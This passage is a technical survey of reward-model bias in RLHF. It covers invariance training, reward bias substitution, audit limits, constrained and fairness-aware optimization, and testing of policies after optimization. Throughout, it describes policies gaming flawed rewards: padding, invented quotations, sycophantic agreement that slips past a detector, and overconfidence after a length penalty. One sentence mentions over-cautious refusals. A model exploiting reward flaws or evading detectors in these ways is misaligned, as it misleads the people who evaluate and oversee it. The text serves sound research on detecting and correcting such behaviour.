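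Best-of-n is less sensitive to a small gap when scores also vary for other reasons. Suppose half of the responses are padded, padding adds 0.2 points, and the scores of both kinds are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then picks a padded response about 59% of the time. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.05 does so 98% of the time, but it is also much stronger optimization. GRPO can be more sensitive to a small gap, because the size of the gap has little effect when nothing else separates the responses.

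The ratio result applies to matched pairs of responses, so averages over all responses can still change. Suppose a reward model gives complete answers a score of 1 and incomplete answers a score of 0, regardless of length. Half of the reference policy's answers are complete. Long answers make up 80% of the complete ones and 30% of the incomplete ones, or 55% overall. At β = 0.2, more than 99% of the optimized policy's answers are complete, so about 80% of them are long. A rise in length after training therefore doesn't prove that the reward model rewards length.

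### Symmetric rewards and lopsided policies

A standard result in reinforcement learning seems to give a stronger guarantee. If swapping left and right changes neither the rewards nor the way actions lead from one state to the next, then at least one optimal policy is symmetric too. If moving left is optimal in some state, moving right is optimal in the mirrored state, so a policy that chooses at random among all the optimal actions treats the two states as mirror images. Other optimal policies may be asymmetric, such as always going left around an obstacle when both routes are equally short.

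When a reward model ignores spelling conventions, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's mix of British and American spelling for each answer. If the reference policy writes each answer with American spelling 90% of the time, the optimal policy does too at every β. The two spellings earn the same reward, but swapping them changes a policy's distance from the reference, so the training objective isn't symmetric and the optimal policy needn't use them equally often.

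If the reference policy were evenly split between the two spellings of every answer, the whole objective would be symmetric. The optimum would be symmetric too, because the KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique. When the reference policy is split 90/10, reaching an even split requires a reward that isn't invariant. It would have to give answers with British spelling a bonus of β · log 9, or 0.11 points at β = 0.05.

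A trained network can also come to depend on a feature that neither the reward nor the reference policy depended on. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, with PPO to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The reward favoured positive text if the rating was above 6 and negative text otherwise. The word "review" appeared before every high rating but had no effect on the reward.

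A policy could earn full reward on such prompts by relying on either the rating or the word. Cruz and colleagues then tested prompts containing only one of them. Across several tasks of this kind, policies did better on these prompts when the relevant feature was easy for the model to detect compared with the irrelevant one.

Including counterexamples in training helped. With the ratings, policies did well on prompts that had the word but not the other feature once such prompts made up 5% of the training set. A task based on counting whitespace needed 50%, and at high percentages the policy began to fail on prompts with both features. The experiments used small models and one irrelevant feature at a time, and Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature. But the failure resembles the arithmetic experiment in which a model trained with an accurate reward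 learned to copy hints.

### Training invariance into a reward model

The most direct way to teach invariance is to show the reward model two responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature and label them a tie. If Δ is the gap between their scores, the loss on the pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which has its minimum of 0.693 at Δ = 0. This pulls hard on large gaps and weakly on small ones. A gap of 2 points raises the loss to 1.127, but a gap of 0.2 raises it only to 0.698. Training can therefore appear finished while gaps remain that a small β would turn into near-certainty.

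*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that a model comes to depend on an irrelevant feature. The preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. Ties remove both, because the two responses are equal in quality and each is labelled the winner half the time.

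Training on a tie has no effect if the reward model already scores both responses equally. Moya and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the best low-compute rule for choosing ties is to train on those with the largest score gaps, which a developer can find just by running the reward model.

Making ties usually requires knowing which features are irrelevant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that avoids this requirement. A language model first lists qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the ties, Crome pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither one answers that question, so any remaining gap in their scores presumably comes from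 style.

This method raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% on the benchmark RewardBench. The ties train the reward model to ignore style when both answers are off topic, but it might still reward style when both are relevant.

Another approach, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from the first part only (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). A second scorer is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that scorer fail. An additional training term limits how much information the first part can hold.

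This objective does not distinguish features that cause people's choices from features that merely predict them. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices. Making the second scorer fail then removes information about length from the part the reward ignores, and may move that information into the part the reward uses.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a split of this kind can work if developers can measure the irrelevant feature and it has a rich enough influence on the responses. A model can then recover the information that is statistically independent of the feature, and a reward computed from that information alone is invariant to the feature. Such a reward also omits any aspect of quality that varies with the feature, as thoroughness may vary with length.

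When developers can't measure the irrelevant feature, Ng and colleagues' method relies on differences between annotators. Their theorem requires that every annotator respond to all the qualities that matter and that no irrelevant feature influence every annotator. So if every annotator has some preference for long answers, the method can't separate length from quality.

### What these methods did after optimization

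Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-n, without training a policy. Gemma-2-9B-IT answered 2,985 prompts from RewardBench, and GPT-4 compared the responses Crome chose with those an ordinary reward model chose.

| n | Crome's choice won | Ordinary model's choice won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

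Srivastava and colleagues suggest that Crome also resists rare exploitable features, which are more likely to turn up at large n. The results in the table don't show this, because at every n Crome won 66–67% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its lead grows with n only because ties become rarer, probably since the two reward models pick the same response less often from a larger set. The safety results fit the suggestion better. On harmful prompts, selection with Crome produced fewer harmful answers than selection with the other reward models, and the difference grew with n. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed similar.

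Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The table shows how often each reward model correctly ranked pairs of mathematics solutions, and the accuracy of the policy trained against it, averaged over the GSM8K and MATH test sets. GoalRM is an alternative that trains the representation to separate preferred from rejected responses, and InfoRM is Miao and colleagues' compression method.

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
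|---|---|---|
| (before PPO) | – | 66.9% |
| ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

CausalRM produced the best policy. The ordinary reward model and InfoRM scored less than 2 percentage points apart on the benchmark, but their policies differed by 20 points, so the benchmark would have been little help in predicting the collapse. In conversation, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy's response in 55% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 12%, with the rest tied.

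The evidence for invariance, however, comes from tests of the reward model, not of these policies. Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average score barely changed, while the other reward models scored long solutions lower. This average pools different problems, so it mixes the effect of length with the arbitrary constant in each problem's scores. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred responses in the training data. On test data where the phrase didn't indicate which response was preferred, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. If invariance had carried over to the policies, we would expect them to be better, but a more accurate reward model could also have improved them.

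Moya and colleagues tested invariance after optimization more directly, on simpler tasks. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, also predicted the answer in the training data. In the test data, those seven fields predicted the worse hotel, so a model that relied on them would do badly.

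With 500 ties chosen by score gap, the trained model was 92.1% accurate on the reversed data, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a second task, where emojis were more common in safe responses during training and less common in the test, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers had created, or at least inserted, the irrelevant features, so they could make nearly perfect ties, which is rarely possible with real data.

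### Substituting one bias for another

A policy may stop exploiting one feature and start exploiting another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other listed features. They measure how much a reward model depends on each feature by fitting its scores on the audit distribution as a weighted sum of the features.

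The standard correction for length subtracts length times its fitted weight from every score. On the audit distribution, this makes the weight on length exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The corrected scores therefore always pass an audit for length, but they can depend on length again when the responses change.

Suppose that, after such a correction, answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. The best straight line through the scores is flat if the audit contains equal numbers of each length. The reference policy writes these lengths 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimized policy writes them 21%, 76% and 3% of the time. The best line through the scores of its answers rises by 0.62 points per 100 tokens, and the average length grows from 150 to 183 tokens.

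Lamparth and colleagues classify what a correction achieves by comparing the optimal policy for the original scores with the optimal policy for the corrected scores, at the same β. They check whether the true reward rose and whether any spurious feature other than the one targeted changed.

A simple case produces four of the possible outcomes. Suppose the length, confidence and quality of the reference policy's responses are jointly Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of all three features, with a weight of 0.1 on length. At the optimum, each feature's average shifts by 1/β times the weighted sum of its covariances with all three features, using the reward model's weights. With β = 0.1, removing the length term lowers average length by 1 and changes the average of each other feature by minus that feature's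 covariance with length.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

Bias substitution also includes cases where another spurious feature changes but the true reward stays the same. If neither changes, Lamparth and colleagues call the correction a silent non-op. They use the term audit-distribution sensitivity for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgments might succeed where one fitted to an AI judge's ratings fails.

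The standard for success is strict, because any change in another spurious feature counts against a correction, even if the change is an improvement. For example, a length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would be a contaminated success.

### Why an audit can't separate the outcomes

The four rows of the table use the same reward model, correction and true reward, and differ only in the reference policy. An audit on a fixed set of responses doesn't involve the reference policy, so it gives the same results for all four.

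Lamparth and colleagues base their theorem about the limits of audits on this. For any β, they construct four such cases in which the scores before and after correction, the true reward and all the features have the same joint distribution on the audit data. Every statistic computed from these quantities, including ranking accuracy, calibration and correlation with length, is therefore the same in all four cases, yet the corrections have the four different outcomes. Adding features or test questions to the audit doesn't help tell the cases apart, but measuring the optimized policies does.

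The theorem depends on the audit responses not coming from the reference policy. If an audit instead scores many responses from the reference policy to each prompt, the covariance rule predicts how every feature changes at the exact optimum, with and without the correction. Such an audit could distinguish the four rows, though at small β it might miss the rare, high-scoring responses that matter most.

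The theorem applies to most benchmarks, because they use fixed responses from many models. But it shows only that misleading cases exist, not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to find out what happens in practice.

### A length penalty in GRPO

The first is the length-penalty experiment that left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more confident but less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. They used free-form factual questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

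| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

At 8 points, every change except the one in MMLU accuracy was statistically significant. At 4 points, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

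Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at 8 points as harmful bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and to reward models' tendency to score confident wording higher even without the penalty. This matches the third row of the Gaussian example, where longer responses are less confident but better.

The numbers fit the definition, but the rise in confidence was smaller than the drop in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the model refused more questions. Pressure to be brief may have made the model's factual answers worse in some other way, and raised its confidence as a side effect. The size of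 the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

The experiment used one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts, but there is some support from other work. In an earlier test of a similar penalty with PPO, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, the policy's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem seemed to be over-cautious refusals. An automated audit of the reward model in the GRPO experiment also found other features that a policy could exploit. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that an AI judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations.

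Length is also linked to sycophancy in models' ordinary responses. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement in such cases, although the GRPO experiment found no increase in its own measure of sycophancy.

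### Two published length corrections, tested again

The second set of experiments re-tested two existing corrections on five reward models. One, a form of post-hoc calibration, fits a smooth curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The other uses a linear probe to find a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction. Three of the researchers had also helped develop the linear probe method.

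Lamparth and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and chose the highest-scoring response to each (best-of-n). The calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses were pooled across prompts. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and the correlations within prompts were different.

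| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
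| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates compare responses chosen with the corrected scores against those chosen with the original scores, with an adjustment for length.

After calibration, three of the five correlations reversed sign, and their average magnitude rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The pooled correlation was a poor target because it includes differences between prompts. If one prompt gets both longer answers and higher scores than another, the curve attributes the difference to length, even though each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. Subtracting the curve then penalizes length too much within each prompt. The probe, which compares responses to the same prompt, moved all five correlations towards zero.

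On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models had a positive correlation within prompts after calibration, and for four of them it was larger in magnitude than before calibration. The accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points for the RewardBench 2 model and changed by less than a point for the others.

Making a reward model depend less on length within prompts didn't reliably improve its selections. Calibration achieved its best win rate with the reward model whose correlation with length became most negative. The probe nearly eliminated the correlation for the RewardBench 2 model, yet produced the lowest win rate in the table. Length carries some information about quality, so zero correlation isn't necessarily the right goal. Lamparth and colleagues also warn that the length-adjusted win rate can change with length. They didn't measure whether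 either correction shifted selection towards another spurious feature.

### What published successes leave open

Even so, the probe results are evidence that removing a bias can help. The probe improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, although GSM8K accuracy rose substantially for only one of them, the older DeBERTa model, from 32.8% to 36.4%. These results and those for Crome and CausalRM make it unlikely that debiasing usually does more harm than good.

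It is less certain whether these methods remove one bias without increasing another. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, counting the two corrections they re-tested, the true reward fell in at least one reported setting. Another 12 reported that the policy improved but didn't measure changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy's responses were.

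This doesn't show that the 12 reported improvements came with another bias. A policy that scores better on a broad test has improved on whatever the test measures, and many users would accept a small shift in style in return. The missing measurements matter most when the other feature is harmful in a way the test doesn't capture. For example, a judge that gives confident answers higher scores would rate a policy as better when it became more overconfident.

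Ordinary audits also remain useful on average, despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and optimized a policy against each. The other reward models then judged each policy's performance. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with its policy's performance of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Audits can miss benefits too. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, extra training to make a reward model more consistent changed its accuracy by at most one percentage point, but human raters found the policy trained against it significantly more useful.

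## Enforcing and checking constraints on the policy itself

A reward model can treat two groups identically while the policy trained against it gives one of them far better answers. Developers can therefore work on the policy's behaviour directly. They can choose the reward to produce the behaviour they want, constrain the behaviour during training, refit the reward model as the policy's responses change, or measure the policy after optimization.

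### The smallest correction to the reward

Suppose a developer doesn't want training to make sycophancy more common than it was in the reference policy. Many policies meet this limit, and Shapira and colleagues look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from π_opt, the policy that training would reach without the limit.

This divergence has two parts. The first depends on how often the behaviour occurs, and the second on how the policy divides probability within each of two groups, responses with the behaviour and responses without it. The second part is zero if the policy keeps π_opt's proportions within each group. The first is smallest if the behaviour's frequency falls only as far as the limit. The best policy therefore multiplies π_opt's probability for every response with the behaviour by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1.

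Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of those responses does exactly this, with a factor of exp(−λ/β). Optimization multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the behaviour to the same average among the others. To cancel that, exp(λ/β) must equal m₁/m₀, so

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative, because the behaviour then becomes rarer without any penalty. The training objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_opt), so the resulting policy also does best on the original objective among all policies that meet the limit. For sycophancy, the penalty applies only where the user's belief is false. Otherwise the policy would learn to contradict users who are right.

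In the earlier example of two types of response with equal mean rewards but unequal variances, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.375/β²), so the penalty on the more variable type is 0.375/β. At β = 0.5 this is 0.75. Optimization adds 1.5 to that type's log-odds and the penalty removes 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so its share stays at 50% instead of rising to 82%. The penalty also lowers the policy's average score from 1.73 to 1.25, which is a real loss only to the extent that the high scores reflected quality.

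The right penalty depends on the strength of optimization. If the developer keeps a penalty of 0.75 but lowers β to 0.25, the more variable type's share rises to 95%. At β = 1, it falls to 41%. Without a penalty, best-of-2 leaves the split equal, so adding a penalty of 0.75 lowers that type's share to 38%.

The penalty can also be hard to estimate from samples. In the earlier example, every correction scores 1, and agreeing responses score 0 except for 1% of them that score 3. The right penalty at β = 0.25 is 0.85. A developer whose sample contains none of the responses that score 3 would calculate a penalty of zero, which would let agreement rise to 97%.

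A separate penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that convey a false belief. This single penalty controls only the average rate of agreement across those prompts. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time on each of two prompts, and agreement earns an extra point of reward on the first prompt but not on the second. At β = 0.5, a shared penalty of 0.5 keeps average agreement at 50%, but the policy agrees 73% of the time on the first prompt and 27% on the second.

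### What happens if the detector misses some cases

To apply the penalty during training, a developer needs a detector that recognizes agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe that reads agreement from a model's internal activations. They warn that agreement is often implicit or conveyed by selective framing, and that a policy might exploit the detector's systematic errors.

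Even a few detector errors can defeat the correction. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user, and the detector misses 5% of those because they agree only by implication. Every agreeing response gets a bonus of 0.5, and β = 0.1. If the developer calculates the penalty from the detector's labels, the detected rate of agreement stays at 47.5%, so the constraint appears to hold. But the actual rate rises from 50% to 94%, because implicit agreement grows from 2.5% of all responses to 46%.

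Shapira and colleagues test whether reward gaps predict the direction of change in sycophancy, but they don't test this correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. That result supports the general approach but doesn't show whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

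### Constraints in the training objective

A developer can also adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training. In constrained or Lagrangian RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the policy maximizes the usual objective subject to a limit c on the average of some measured behaviour g. Training uses the reward r − λg, and λ rises when the average of g over the policy's current responses is above c and falls, though never below zero, when it is below c.

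If the reward model and β stay fixed and training reaches the exact optimum, λ settles at the shared penalty for that limit. Adjusting λ during training has an advantage over calculating it in advance, because the measurements come from the policy being trained. As optimization makes a rare, high-scoring behaviour more common, the behaviour starts to appear in the samples and λ can change accordingly.

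At that point, the limit holds on average over the training prompts, as measured by the detector. It may fail on individual prompts, on a different mix of prompts, or after further training. If the policy is a neural network, it may also never settle, with λ and the behaviour rising and falling in turn. The developer therefore has to check the final policy separately. This takes many samples when violations are rare, since 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 responses without a violation.

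The wording of a fairness constraint also matters. In the earlier example, two groups get good answers 10% and 2% of the time under the reference policy, with a 1-point reward gap for both. At β = 0.5, ordinary optimization raises these rates to 45% and 13%. If the groups are equally common and the constraint requires equal rates, the best policy gives both groups good answers 26% of the time. It does this partly by giving group 1 worse answers, and the overall rate of good answers falls from 29% to 26%. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum rate for each group instead. Raising group 2 to 45% without lowering group 1 requires a bonus of 0.85 points for group 2's good answers, and moves the policy further from the reference on group 2's prompts.

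Choi and colleagues use a Lagrangian to train fair reward models and say that their framework extends to DPO, where β · log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward. Applying a parity constraint directly to that implied reward would equalize how far training moves the policy for each group, but the groups could still end up at different rates. The rates of 45% and 13% would satisfy the constraint, because both groups have the same 1-point gap.

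A penalty on outcomes has to use the policy's own probabilities, and in DPO it usually covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the policy gives group 1 the good answer 60% of the time, the bad answer 20% of the time, and some other answer the remaining 20%. For group 2, the good answer has a probability of 15% and the bad answer 5%. The good answer is three times as likely as the bad one in both groups, so a penalty that compares only those two answers detects no disparity. But group 1 gets the good answer four times as often as group 2, which sampling the policy's responses would clearly show.

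### Reweighting a policy after training

Retraining a policy may be too slow or expensive when fairness requirements change. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) leave a trained policy's parameters unchanged and adjust its choices while it runs.

The method measures fairness with a welfare function that sorts the parties' total rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest total the most weight. If two people have totals of 10 and 2, for example, giving one more point to the person with 2 adds more welfare than giving it to the other. The best action therefore depends on the rewards each party has already received, so the method keeps running totals. A separate critic network uses these totals to estimate how much each action will add to final welfare if the original policy makes all later choices. The method then multiplies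 each action's probability by an exponential of this estimate, just as the KL-regularized optimum multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward.

The guarantee holds only near the original policy, because the formula is optimal for an approximate objective that averages over situations the original policy reaches. As the adjusted policy acts differently, it reaches other situations, and the approximation becomes less reliable.

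The theory also uses two different measures of fairness. Siddique and colleagues argue that the right goal is the welfare of the average totals, but their equivalence theorem concerns the average welfare of individual runs. Suppose a policy flips a coin to give 10 points to one of two people, and welfare gives the smaller total a weight of 2 and the larger a weight of 1. The average totals are 5 and 5, so their welfare is 15, but the welfare of each run is 10. The average welfare of runs can't exceed the welfare of the average totals, so increasing the average welfare of runs still raises a lower bound on the stated goal.

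In practice, the method rescales the critic's estimates for the available actions to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Like GRPO's normalization, this discards the size of the differences, so the method can reweight actions that hardly differ in fairness as strongly as actions that differ a lot.

The experiments use simulated control tasks, not language models. In a task about conserving two species, the reweighted policies kept the populations more balanced than either the original policies or policies trained for welfare from the start, and their total reward was competitive. Results were weaker in a task with four crops. Reweighting raised a PPO policy's total reward from 700 to 804, but one crop still supplied 90% of that total and the least-collected crop supplied only 0.03 points. A PPO policy trained for welfare collected 52 points from its least-collected crop, but its total reward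 was 483.

Applying this to a language model would require observing how well the model serves each group during deployment. The totals for different groups would also come from separate conversations, so the answer one user gets could depend on how earlier users had fared.

### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues would ideally refit the reward model after every update, with the original comparisons reweighted to suit the current policy. Because that takes too much compute, they train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model, and continue, for two or three stages in all. After each refit they also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, since the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

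A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses in each dataset.

| Task and model | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
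| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others use one each. In another test on summaries, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three stages.

Much of the gain comes from the new KL penalty. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty and keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4 points are not much larger than the standard deviation across seeds, which was 2.7 points for PPO in the main experiment.

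It is also doubtful that the weights explain those 4 points. Exact weights vary too much to be usable, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them by raising each to the power 0.001. A comparison that should count a million times as much as another then counts only 1.4% more. Their proof that the refitted reward model approaches the best available one assumes exact weights. The experiment doesn't include refitting without weights, so the gain might come partly from a fresh reward model whose errors the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit.

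The new KL penalty has a drawback for constraints. If the scores stayed the same and every stage reached its optimum, three stages at β = 0.05 would be equivalent to one stage at β = 0.017. A bonus of 0.05 points for padding would then raise padded answers from 50% of responses to 95%, compared with 73% after a single stage at β = 0.05. Refitting would have to reduce the bonus to prevent this, but Ackermann and colleagues measured only win rates and gold scores, not calibration, fairness or other constraints.

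A developer could apply the same weights to a fairness or calibration constraint, so that it holds for the current policy's responses instead of the reference policy's. But small groups would soon have too little data. Each comparison's weight is the product of two density ratios, so if the square of the density ratio averages 5 under the reference policy on every prompt, the square of the weight averages 25, and 50 comparisons from one group carry about as much information as 2. The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which may be unavailable for responses from people or from other companies' models. Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses avoids both problems but takes more human work.

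### Testing after optimization

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements on optimized policies can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true reward. The evaluator needs one policy optimized against the original scores and another optimized against the corrected scores, and must know the true reward and every listed feature for both policies' responses. An audit on fixed responses can't reliably make this distinction.

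The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection by these same measurements, namely how the true reward changed and whether any other spurious feature changed on average. When neither changed, the KL divergence between the two policies shows whether the correction changed the policy at all.

Their advice for researchers leads to a procedure that a developer could follow for any constraint:

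1. Before testing, list the features to track and decide how large a change would matter. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the constraint itself.
2. Choose at least two reference policies from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
3. Optimize each reference policy against the original scores and again against the corrected scores, using best-of-n or a short run of PPO or GRPO.
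4. On new prompts, compare the two optimized policies with each other and with their reference policy. Report the true reward and every listed feature, with uncertainties.
5. Report how spread out the scores were before and after the correction.

Step 4's comparison with the reference policy is an addition to their advice. Without it, a developer would learn whether the correction helped, but not whether training had made the behaviour more common than it was at the start.

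Step 5 matters because a correction can change the scale of the scores. If it shrinks every gap between scores by a fifth, training at the same β is equivalent to training on the original scores with β raised by a quarter. The policy then moves less, and a bias may appear to shrink only because optimization was weaker. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread before training makes the comparison fairer. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

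If the true reward falls, the developer can repeat the test with part of the correction, such as a quarter or half. Lamparth and colleagues use partial corrections to distinguish two causes. If the correction was too large, a smaller one should work. If it removed something that reflected real quality, such as the thoroughness of longer answers, rescaling the correction generally won't fix the problem.

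Testing with best-of-n takes less compute than a training run, but it can miss failures that occur in training. With n = 16, a violation rate that starts at 0.1% can reach at most 1.6%, while KL-regularized training can raise it much further. Best-of-n also can't reveal learned behavior that generalizes from one prompt to another, as when a model learned to copy hints. A short training run can reveal this, but the final run's result may differ, even in direction, if that run is longer or uses a smaller β, so testing at several optimization strengths is safer.

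Results also vary between training runs. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 4 percentage points, but this accounts only for the sampling of responses. In the length-penalty experiment, factual accuracy remained very uncertain even with four training runs, so a developer would learn more from extra runs than from extra responses.

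Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that comparing averages can miss some changes. Reporting results separately for each type of prompt would catch changes that cancel out in the average, as in the stories about nurses and engineers.

True reward is often the hardest item to measure. Mathematics answers can be checked against a solution, but advice and essays have to be judged by humans or by another model, and that model may share the reward model's biases.

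Even a careful test covers only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues say it can certify "no substitution within the measured panel", and other features remain open to exploitation. The reward model in their length-penalty experiment favoured triple spaces between words and invented quotations, and a policy could learn either without any change in length, confidence or sycophancy. The test also becomes less informative if developers try many corrections and keep the one that scores best, because some will look good by chance or will have moved the bias to an unmeasured feature. Setting aside a few features until the final test would help catch this.
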